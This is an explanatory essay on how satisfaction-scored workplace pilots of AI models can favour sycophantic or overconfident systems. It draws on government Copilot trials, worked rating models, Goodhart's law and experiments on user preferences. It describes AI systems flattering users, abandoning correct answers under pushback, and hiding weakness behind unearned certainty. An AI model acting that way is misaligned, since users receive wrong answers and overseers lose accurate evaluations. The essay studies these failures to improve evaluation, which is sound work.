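# Why user-satisfaction pilots may select for sycophantic or overconfident AI systems

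## What is a user-satisfaction pilot, and what does it measure?

A user-satisfaction pilot is a limited trial of an AI system inside an organisation, after which the organisation judges the system mainly by what users report, such as how satisfied they are, whether they would recommend it and how much time they think it saved. The method is inexpensive, but someone who asked a question because they did not know the answer is badly placed to grade the reply. Sycophancy and overconfidence can make an assistant more pleasant to use, and users can mistake them for strengths, so a pilot scored on satisfaction may reward them. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than the system's rate of correct answers justifies.

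### How a pilot runs

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, is one of the fullest public accounts of such a pilot. Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the department gave licences to 3,549 staff across 12 business areas, all in central offices rather than Jobcentres. The licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served rather than at random. Staff used the tool for their ordinary work, and 89% said they had learned it at least partly by exploring on their own. In the second half of February, the department surveyed every licence holder, and 1,716 (48%) replied. It also interviewed 19 users and surveyed 2,535 staff without licences, a comparison that earlier UK government evaluations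 had lacked.

Pilots survey their users on different timetables. The UK's Government Digital Service handed out 20,000 licences for three months and sent one survey towards the end (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency surveyed staff before, during and after its trial, and its *Evaluation findings* list 1,556, 1,159 and 831 respondents for the three rounds. Pennsylvania's state government had employees fill in regular surveys for about the first eight weeks of a ChatGPT pilot and an exit survey at the end, GovTech reported. Vendors also supply templates, such as Microsoft's *Review success measures and user survey results*, which recommends a baseline survey shortly before launch, repeat surveys every few weeks and a satisfaction survey 90 days after launch. Its sample questions cover awareness, interest, training, support and encouragement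 from managers, but not whether Copilot's output was correct.

Then someone with a budget decides whether to renew the licences, extend them to more staff or let them lapse.

The Work and Pensions analysts acknowledged several weaknesses in their design. Volunteers may be keener on technology than their colleagues, nobody took measurements before the trial, and every outcome was self-reported. The analysts also warned of acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to give positive answers whatever they really think. Self-reporting is the most important limitation for accuracy, because the evaluation measured accuracy only as users perceived it. For example, 85% rated Copilot's summaries of Teams meetings as good or very good. People who attended a meeting can judge its notes reasonably well, but they are much less able to judge a summary of a report they have not read. Several interviewees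 said they trusted the tool less on unfamiliar material.

### The usual measures

The most common instrument is a satisfaction scale, with either labels ("very satisfied", "somewhat satisfied") or numbers. Ratings reflect the whole experience, including speed, ease of use, tone, and whether the tool works inside Outlook. That breadth helps in judging whether staff will put up with the tool, but it makes it hard to tell what they liked about it. Satisfaction does not even track perceived time savings very closely. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour.

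The Net Promoter Score (NPS) comes from market research, where the consultant Fred Reichheld popularised it in 2003. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product. Those who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 as passives, and those at 6 or below as detractors. The score is

$$\text{NPS} = \%\,\text{promoters} - \%\,\text{detractors},$$

so it runs from −100 to 100. If 45 users out of 100 are promoters, 41 passives and 14 detractors, the NPS is 31, which happens to be the figure in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). A group with 31 promoters, 69 passives and no detractors at all would also score 31. The formula throws away the difference between a tool that some people dislike and one that nobody dislikes, and it contains nothing about why anyone would recommend it. An average recommendation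 rating, such as the 8.2 out of 10 that the Government Digital Service published, is a different statistic, and no NPS follows from it. The label travels loosely in any case: in Microsoft's sample questionnaire it stands beside a question about how far the respondent's awareness of Copilot has grown.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have an advantage over surveys because each rating belongs to a particular answer, so an evaluator can check whether that answer was right. But users rarely press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers and found ratings on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. By analysing the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, they got a signal from about 8% of interactions. They also warned that both kinds of feedback reflect users' perceptions, so a user may be annoyed by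 a correct reply they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

Usage figures record behaviour, so politeness does not distort them as it can survey answers, but the threshold for counting someone as a user can be low. The Government Digital Service counted anyone with at least one Copilot interaction in the previous 30 days as active, and adoption by that measure stayed at around 80%. People also use tools that do not help them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave participants short, simple tasks and the option of using a chatbot. Participants used it on 47% of the tasks, with no detectable saving in time or effort. In a further experiment, participants assigned to use AI on two opening tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later ones, compared with 27.7% among those who had started without it. Heavy use late in a pilot may therefore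 be partly a result of earlier use.

Self-reported time saved is the figure most likely to end up in a business case. The Government Digital Service asked users to pick a band for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It took the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and arrived at an average of 26 minutes a day. Users answering this question have to compare their day with an imagined one without the tool, and people are poor at estimating the difference. In the trial behind *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, now thinks it likely that developers work faster with AI than they did in early 2025, though its newer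 experiment could not measure the gain reliably because so many developers avoided doing tasks without AI. For pilots, the important finding is the misjudgement of about 40 percentage points, and it is not limited to programmers. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed their documentation time had fallen, but the physicians' beliefs bore no overall relation to the measured change.

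Even timing users with a stopwatch would miss some of the time a task takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that some apparent savings only move time from writing to reading, or from the user to whoever later finds the mistake. A worker who trusts the AI too much and skips the checking records a shorter time. The errors that slip through also take up time, but often somebody else's, after the survey has closed.

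Users know things that nobody else knows, chiefly what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that AI models revising their answers fixed targeted problems significantly more often when they had the user's feedback, and that AI judges frequently failed to recognise the corrected version as the better one. A user's complaint can therefore be very informative. The absence of complaints is harder to interpret, because users don't lower their ratings for errors they miss. It depends on the detection rate, which is the share of a system's errors that its users notice.

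### Sycophancy, overconfidence and calibration

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a wide range of behaviour. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and distinguished deference to a user's position from deference to the user as a person.

Deference to a position is easiest to see with facts. Suppose a caseworker asks how many days lie between 1 March and 1 April, and the assistant correctly answers 31. The caseworker says it must be 30, and the assistant apologises and changes its answer to 30. The 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed gave this behaviour, moving from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback, the highest sycophancy rating of the 24 on the list. Even a mild challenge can cause it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged models only with "Are you sure?", and one model tended to treat doubt as a sign of error even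 when it had been right. Another did better, abandoning 2 correct answers but correcting 7 wrong ones, which raised its total from 169 correct to 174.

Changing an answer is not a fault in itself. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven leading models and object to the usual "flip rate" because it does not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven leading models differed substantially in how often they gave up correct answers when presented with counter-arguments, and that their accuracy scores did not capture those differences.

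Social sycophancy need not contain a false statement. For example, a manager might paste in a plan for a second shop, with no estimate of the rent, and ask for an opinion, and the assistant might call the plan brilliant and compliment the manager's strategic instincts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) puts strong praise for weak work in the most extreme category of its scoring guide. People disagree about milder versions. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated unwarranted praise at 1.74 on a scale from −3 to +3, but rated deference through tone or the avoidance of criticism close to neutral. A pilot team that has not agreed on a definition could easily disagree about whether its assistant is sycophantic.

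A system is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, and well calibrated when the two match, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose three systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. The first gives every answer 90% confidence, so it is overconfident by 20 points. The second gives every answer 70% confidence, which is calibrated but of little help in deciding which answers to check. The third gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 answers at 50%, of which 25 are right. It is also calibrated, and a user who checks only the less certain half will check 25 of its 30 errors. Many assistants give no percentages, so users have to infer confidence from wording such as "definitely" or "this may depend on".

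An assistant can be overconfident without being sycophantic, as when it keeps defending a wrong answer however often the user challenges it. One that gives in may have both faults, if it sounds as certain of its second answer as it did of its first.

### Learning from human preferences

User approval often shapes a language model before any pilot begins. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect preference data by showing people two or more answers to the same request and recording which one they prefer. They use this data to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters tend to favour agreement or a confident tone, training encourages those as well as correct answers. In a survey by Ye and colleagues,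 88.7% of experts agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, though this is expert opinion rather than experimental evidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the same explanation. A workplace pilot does not normally retrain anything, but it applies a similar kind of judgement again, to finished products.

### Three decisions, and the question

The effect of a biased rating depends on the decision it informs. The simplest decision is whether to adopt a system at all. The two large UK trials tested only Copilot, so if staff overrated it, the organisation was buying a worse product than it believed. The ratings could not have put a more accurate rival at a disadvantage, because neither trial included a rival.

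When a pilot instead compares several systems, a bias common to all of them cancels out. If staff add a point to every assistant that agrees with them, and all the assistants agree equally often, the ranking stays the same. The bias does harm when it raises one system's rating more than another's. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a head-to-head trial at UCLA in which researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI note-taking tools or to their usual practice. About 15% of those who received a tool never used it, and ratings from users leave out such people.

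An organisation may also use a pilot to choose settings or a personality for a system it already has, such as how warm or brief it should be and how readily it should contradict users. Because the candidates then share the same underlying model, their ratings are likely to depend largely on manner. Developers face the same choice when they release systems to the public. *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?*, in Computer Weekly, reports that users objected when OpenAI released a less agreeable ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, and that the company's representatives promised later versions would be "warmer and friendlier".

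For both of these comparative choices, let $R$ be a candidate's average user rating and $A$ its accuracy, the share of the organisation's own tasks on which the user ends up with a correct answer. The question is when the candidate with the highest $R$ differs from the one with the highest $A$. A mismatch alone would not show sycophancy or overconfidence, because staff may prefer a less accurate assistant for being faster or for working inside their email. The specific concern about satisfaction pilots is that agreement and unearned certainty raise $R$ by enough, and unequally enough between candidates, to change which one wins.

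## How can choosing the best-rated system mean choosing a less accurate one?

A less accurate system can earn the higher average rating if users miss most of its errors and like something else about it. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how many errors users have to miss, and how much they have to like the other quality, for this to happen.

### Systems A and B

Suppose users start from a rating of 100 and take off one point for every percentage point of errors they notice. They may also add an agreement bonus, which is the extra rating an answer earns because it agrees with the user, with its correctness held fixed. A system's expected rating is then

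$$R = 100 - d\,e + b,$$

where $e$ is the error rate in percentage points, $d$ is the detection rate and $b$ is the agreement bonus.

Suppose two systems each start with a score of 100 and lose one point for every 1% of answers that users notice are wrong. System A gets 10% of its answers wrong. System B gets 16% wrong but gains 3 points because it agrees with users more often. If users notice a quarter of all errors, A loses 2.5 points and scores 97.5, while B loses 4, gains 3 and scores 99. An organisation that goes by the ratings picks B and gets 60% more errors.

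B's six extra points of error lower its rating by $6d$ points, so A gets the higher rating only when $6d$ is greater than 3, that is, when users notice more than half of the errors. This threshold depends on the assumptions. If users took off two points for each point of noticed error instead of one, A and B would tie at a detection rate of 0.25.

Suppose instead that there is no bonus, but B sounds so confident that users notice only 15% of its errors, while they still notice 25% of A's. B loses 2.4 points and A loses 2.5, so B scores slightly higher. Without a bonus, B scores higher whenever the share of its errors that users notice is less than 62.5% of the share they notice for A, because A makes 62.5% as many errors as B.

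It helps to split each rating into three parts: the system's accuracy, the errors that users failed to notice, and the bonus.

| | Accuracy | Unnoticed errors | Agreement bonus | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 7.5 | 0 | 97.5 |
| System B, agreeable | 84 | 12 | 3 | 99 |
| System B, confident | 84 | 13.6 | 0 | 97.6 |

Users rate an error they don't notice as if it were a correct answer. This shrinks A's lead but doesn't reverse the order by itself. If users caught a quarter of each system's errors and gave neither system a bonus, A would still lead by 97.5 to 96, so a six-point difference in accuracy would become a 1.5-point difference in rating. B can overtake A only if it gets a bonus that A doesn't, which sycophancy can provide, or if its errors are harder to spot, which overconfidence can cause.

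The errors users don't notice are also the ones that do the damage, so confidence that hides errors makes the work worse even as it raises the rating. If users correct every mistake they catch, 7.5 of every 100 answers from A stay wrong, compared with 12 from the agreeable B and 13.6 from the confident B.

### More users do not help

Individual ratings vary a great deal, so a small pilot may pick either system by chance. Suppose slow replies and other annoyances outside the formula lower both systems' average ratings by 18 points, to 79.5 for A and 81 for the agreeable B. Suppose also that each user gives either a thumbs-up, scored as 100, or a thumbs-down, scored as 0. With averages near 80, individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 40 points.

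With $n$ raters per system, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $40\sqrt{2/n}$. With 200 raters per system, the standard error is 4 points, much more than the true gap of 1.5, and B scores higher in about 65% of pilots. With 5,000, it falls to 0.8 points, and B scores higher in about 97%.

The less accurate system is therefore more likely to win the larger pilot than the small one. Extra raters reduce noise, the chance variation that averages out over many ratings, but not bias, an error that pushes in the same direction every time. A could win the small pilot only because of noise. Randomly allocating users would not help either, because two similar groups will tend to miss the same kinds of error. If a competent marker instead checked just 200 answers from each system against the truth, A would come out ahead about 96% of the time.

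The confident version of B leads by only 0.1 points, so even with 5,000 raters per system it would win about 55% of pilots. Raising that to 97% would take more than a million raters per system. The ratings in this case are close to useless, though not reliably wrong, and the organisation would conclude from them that the two products were about equally good.

### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* also lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, two of which are relevant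 to pilots.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the measure equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. A candidate's expected advantage in quality is then its advantage on the measure multiplied by

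$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, a system that scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. The buyer will be disappointed, but the top scorer is still the most likely to be the best.

The discrepancy between B's rating and its accuracy is not independent noise, because it grows with B's errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this kind of dependence. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. When the two are jointly normal, the average value of the goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

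$$\frac{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\text{Var}(M)}\; m.$$

They prove this for cases where the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The fraction is then always positive, so raising the measure also raises the goal. They call this outcome "benign", although the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the very top scorers. If the discrepancy varies more than the goal, the fraction can turn negative. That requires the discrepancy to rise by more than a point, on average, for every point of accuracy lost. From A to the agreeable B, accuracy falls by 6 points while the discrepancy (unnoticed errors plus bonus) rises by 7.5, from 7.5 to 15.

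Choosing from a shortlist makes this more likely. Across all AI systems, satisfaction probably tracks accuracy quite well, because bad systems annoy people. But an organisation usually pilots two or three good systems. Their accuracy may differ by only a few points, so differences in manner can account for much of the difference in ratings.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection is strong enough to reach unusual cases, where the usual correlation between measure and goal no longer holds. How bad this gets depends on how common extreme discrepancies between the two are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct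 an example in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. These results describe selection from the far end of a distribution, which is much stronger than choosing between two or three products.

### Judging a source without knowing the answer

Economists had already studied the same problem in employees and newspapers. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled firms that reward workers on a supervisor's subjective judgement. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the set-up. A boss needs to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can get a better estimate with effort. If nobody will learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own figure. This encourages effort, since careful and rough estimates both cluster around the truth, but it also encourages the employee to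 find out what the boss thinks.

Suppose a project will cost £100,000, the boss guesses £110,000 and the employee estimates £98,000. An honest report would be £12,000 away from the boss's guess. A report of £109,000 would be only £1,000 away, so it would earn the employee more, even though it is further from the true cost.

In Prendergast's model, the urge to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work, not from anyone's vanity. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports. This suggests that a good part of the problem lies in rewarding workers only for how close their reports are to the boss's opinion. *Why Yes Men* objects that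 bosses who followed the model would hide their opinions until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make them plain. Chatbot users often do the same by including the answer they expect in the question.

The boss's half of the model carries over to a pilot, since a user who cannot check an answer has little to compare it with except their own guess. The employee's half does not carry over directly, because a finished assistant is not working for a bonus.

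*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that consumers who are unsure how good a news source is can rationally infer that it is better when its reports match what they already believed. In the paper's model, news firms respond by slanting their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the firms.

For example, a user correctly believes that a certain kind of claim is true 80% of the time. She consults a source that is equally likely to be perfect or to be right only 60% of the time. A perfect source would confirm such claims 80% of the time, and the weaker one would confirm them 56% of the time. If the source confirms a claim, she should raise her estimate of the probability that it is perfect from 50% to 59%, and if it contradicts the claim, she should lower that estimate to 31%.

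This works well as long as the source is honest. But a source that always agreed with her would get a better reputation than a perfect one, despite being wrong about a fifth of the claims. It would earn 59% every time, while the perfect source, which has to contradict her on that fifth, would average 53%.

She could protect herself by expecting flattery. If she knew that the weaker source always agreed, agreement would lower her estimate to 44%, and disagreement would prove that she had the perfect source. Similarly, in a model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users who know how sycophantic an AI is discount its advice correctly on average, while naive users, who underestimate its sycophancy, mistake some of the flattery for evidence. People in a pilot have often had only weeks to learn how readily a new system agrees with them, so many are probably closer to the naive users.

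Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence about the truth. For systems A and B, that means a higher detection rate, though it also matters which answers people check.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company whose AI is less reliable in the user's field than the company advertises. The company wants to hide this and gains nothing from agreement itself. They point out that Gentzkow and Shapiro's result depends on reports that name one of two possibilities. When the answer is an estimate on a continuous scale, a well-informed source departs further from what the user expected, because it gives its own evidence more weight. A company that wants a weaker model to look strong should therefore exaggerate the model's estimates, which is closer to overconfidence than to flattery. In one of their examples,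 in which users check a quarter of all answers at random, the company's best policy is to place every estimate about 1.19 times as far from the user's expectation as the evidence warrants.

The result changes when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. If the reliability figures stay the same and the checking rate rises from zero towards a quarter as answers become more surprising, the company does best by shading about 85% of its model's assessments towards the user's view, because users are less likely to check answers they agree with. The theoretical model assumes that the company commits to a reporting policy in advance and that users know what it is, so it describes an incentive, not how any actual product behaves.

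The same habit of checking would distort a pilot even if nobody behaved strategically. Suppose that 12 of B's 16 errors per 100 answers agree with what the user already thought, and that users notice 10% of those and 25% of the other four. B then loses 2.2 points for noticed errors while A loses 2.5, so B wins even without a bonus for agreement. Evaluators therefore could not rule out a bias towards sycophantic systems just by finding that users do not especially enjoy agreement.

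Comparing two systems side by side can work much better, at least in theory. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, both of whom want to be chosen. The judge has rough knowledge of her own, so she can rule out answers that are too far off. In the best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth. The judge picks the expert two-thirds of the time when her knowledge is as vague as the model allows, and about 89% of the time when her margin of error is a quarter as wide.

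This depends on how she handles close calls. When both answers look plausible, she has to lean towards the one she would have thought less likely beforehand, which removes the quack's reason to pander. If she chooses at random instead, the quack goes back to safe answers that she is likely to accept. Some pandering also returns when one of the two starts with a better reputation, as a well-known vendor might. Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to choosing which AI system to deploy, but users in a satisfaction pilot often see only one system, and they report how much they liked it instead of trying to work out which system knew more. An agreement bonus would also make them lean towards the answer they already thought more likely in close calls.

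### Selection and training

Choosing between finished systems puts much weaker pressure on behaviour than training a system on ratings does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training as a reweighting of the answers a model already gives. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score from the reward model and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its answers and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest. The share of flattering answers rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 83% at $\beta = 3$.

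The second case is closer to a pilot. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Selection pressure grows with $N$. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 3 answers is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. An organisation comparing three assistants is doing something like best-of-3 sampling, except that it chooses once rather than for every answer.

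To measure the effect of increasing selection pressure, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell, both with best-of-$n$ sampling, using up to 60,000 answers, and with reinforcement learning. Their formula shows that independent, normally distributed noise could not have produced the fall. The early rise is mildly encouraging for pilots, since light selection on an imperfect measure improved results. But the imitation reward models learned directly from the standard they were supposed to match, whereas a satisfaction survey has no such connection to accuracy. In the case of A and B, even light selection on satisfaction favours the less accurate system.

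Choosing from a shortlist applies weaker pressure than training, which limits the size of the mistake, but it can still favour the wrong system. At worst, a biased pilot picks the worst system on the shortlist, whereas training can make a model more sycophantic than any of them. Shapira and colleagues stress that, in their analysis, optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward and does not create one, so both processes depend on what people reward.

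If enough buyers choose systems by satisfaction scores, vendors also have a reason to train for satisfaction. Each buyer's choice may select only weakly for sycophancy or overconfidence, but many such choices could lead developers to select strongly for them.

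## Do people rate agreement above accuracy?

People discussing their opinions or personal lives with a chatbot usually rate it higher when it sides with them than when it challenges them. There is less evidence on factual tasks, and it is less consistent. In one experiment, users rated a sycophantic assistant about as highly as a far more useful one, and in others, extra sycophancy lowered an assistant's ratings.

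To measure how much agreement raises ratings, experimenters would ideally show people equally correct answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user. Most have instead compared whole chatbots, which also differ in tone and often in accuracy.

### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four chatbots from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user's first message. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user offered a genuine reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree even when it had doubts, and never tell users they were wrong. The default version got no special instructions.

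All four versions got 53% or 54% of exam questions right when no user opinion was attached. But by the end of conversations in which a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the objective version was right on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version on 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one on 8.7%.

The default version was already quite sycophantic. On one set of survey questions, its answers matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. The default version also gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or piece of mathematics when the user said they liked it. This happened in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with 65.2% for the objective version.

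Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions, assigned at random. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26. The satisfaction gap was 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90) after adjustment for differences between participants and topics. The objective version also scored about half a point below both sycophantic versions. An organisation using these scores to choose its assistant's personality would have ranked last the version that best resisted pressure.

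It might not have lost much by that choice. In a second study, 198 people each drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. A separate AI model scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had helped. Average scores rose by between 0.24 points (hard-sycophantic) and 0.34 points (objective), but Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in the quality of the final drafts after allowing for the quality of the first ones. The objective version's sterner feedback led people to add about 15 words to their emails, compared with about 9 for the default. The tasks may have been too easy for better advice to matter.

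The accuracy figures and the satisfaction figures come from different tasks. Whether a four-day week should become standard has no factually correct answer, so participants never had to choose between agreement and accuracy. The results show that behaviour that protects accuracy in one setting lowers ratings in another, but not that anyone preferred a wrong answer.

The prompts also changed several things at once. The objective version was told to skip unnecessary praise, keep answers short and flag flaws "even when not asked", while the sycophantic versions were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. The objective version was also told to admit uncertainty with phrases such as "I am not certain, but", while the soft-sycophantic one was told to express as little doubt as possible. Participants may have disliked the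 disagreement, the curtness, the hedging or some mixture of them. The distinction matters in practice because a vendor can make an accurate assistant warmer without making it more likely to agree with users.

In the experiment, users gave lower ratings to AI that agreed less than they were used to, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. The default already averaged 4.41 out of 5, which may have left little room for higher scores.

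### Personal advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) has less of a problem with confusing tone and agreement. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

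Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments where everyone knew they were dealing with an AI, they also reported 6% to 8% more trust in the system's competence and 6% to 9% more trust in its integrity, and were 13% more willing to use it again. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

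One of the imagined-dispute experiments, with 804 people, varied style separately from content. Half of the endorsing replies and half of the critical ones were warm and human-like, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. Style alone did not significantly affect ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return. It had an effect only in combination with sycophancy, and only on trust in the system's integrity. People rated replies that took their side higher even when the tone was neutral. Tone is therefore less likely to explain all of Naveed and Fain's result, though people probably mind criticism of their own conduct more than criticism of their views on plastic bags.

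If the forum's verdict counts as the correct answer, this is fairly direct evidence that people rate agreement above accuracy. But participants did not see themselves as choosing one over the other, and they frequently described the sycophantic systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A satisfaction survey that asked how objective or honest an assistant was could easily repeat the same mistake.

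The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Part of the gap could therefore come from people's dislike of being told off. A tactful assistant might avoid that reaction by giving both sides.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, in random order. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's views, another offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the third questioned the user's reasoning. All three used the same model and the same instructions about tone. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose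 the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot gave reasons that had little to do with its advice. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were the most likely to call their choice the most objective. In another of the five studies, 391 people rated either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot after a conversation. The sycophantic one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognising the user's strengths, but the two scored almost the same on practical advice and new perspectives.

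Asking about usefulness did not filter out the effect of agreement over a longer period. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which each person talked to one assigned chatbot in 12 sessions. People assigned the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than those assigned the neutral or challenging versions did, and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. They also felt better understood from the start, and that feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. Designers of a pilot of similar length could not assume that the appeal would wear off.

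Both of these comparisons have features that may enlarge the effect. The topics in the three-week study were deliberately chosen to involve questionable actions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where agreement and good advice differ most often. And because ordinary models tend to validate users, Ibrahim and colleagues created the neutral chatbot by using a second pass of the model to remove affirming language from each reply. This may also have removed some warmth, despite the shared instructions about tone.

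### When more agreement lowers ratings

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the largest experiment to test whether users want even more sycophancy, found that they did not. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of thirty decision tasks, which included forecasting the stock market, choosing investments, updating a probability based on evidence, and deciding how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with the same model instructed to be more sycophantic.

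The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again in a later task, a choice that carried a real incentive, though the evidence for this is weaker ($p < 0.10$).

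The ordinary chatbot got higher ratings than the more sycophantic version, and it also did more to improve people's decisions. Compared with no chat, talking to it brought the choices of participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy on tasks with right answers by 0.12. The more sycophantic version did less to bring people together. Most of the 249 researchers who predicted the results had expected even the ordinary chatbot to drive people further apart.

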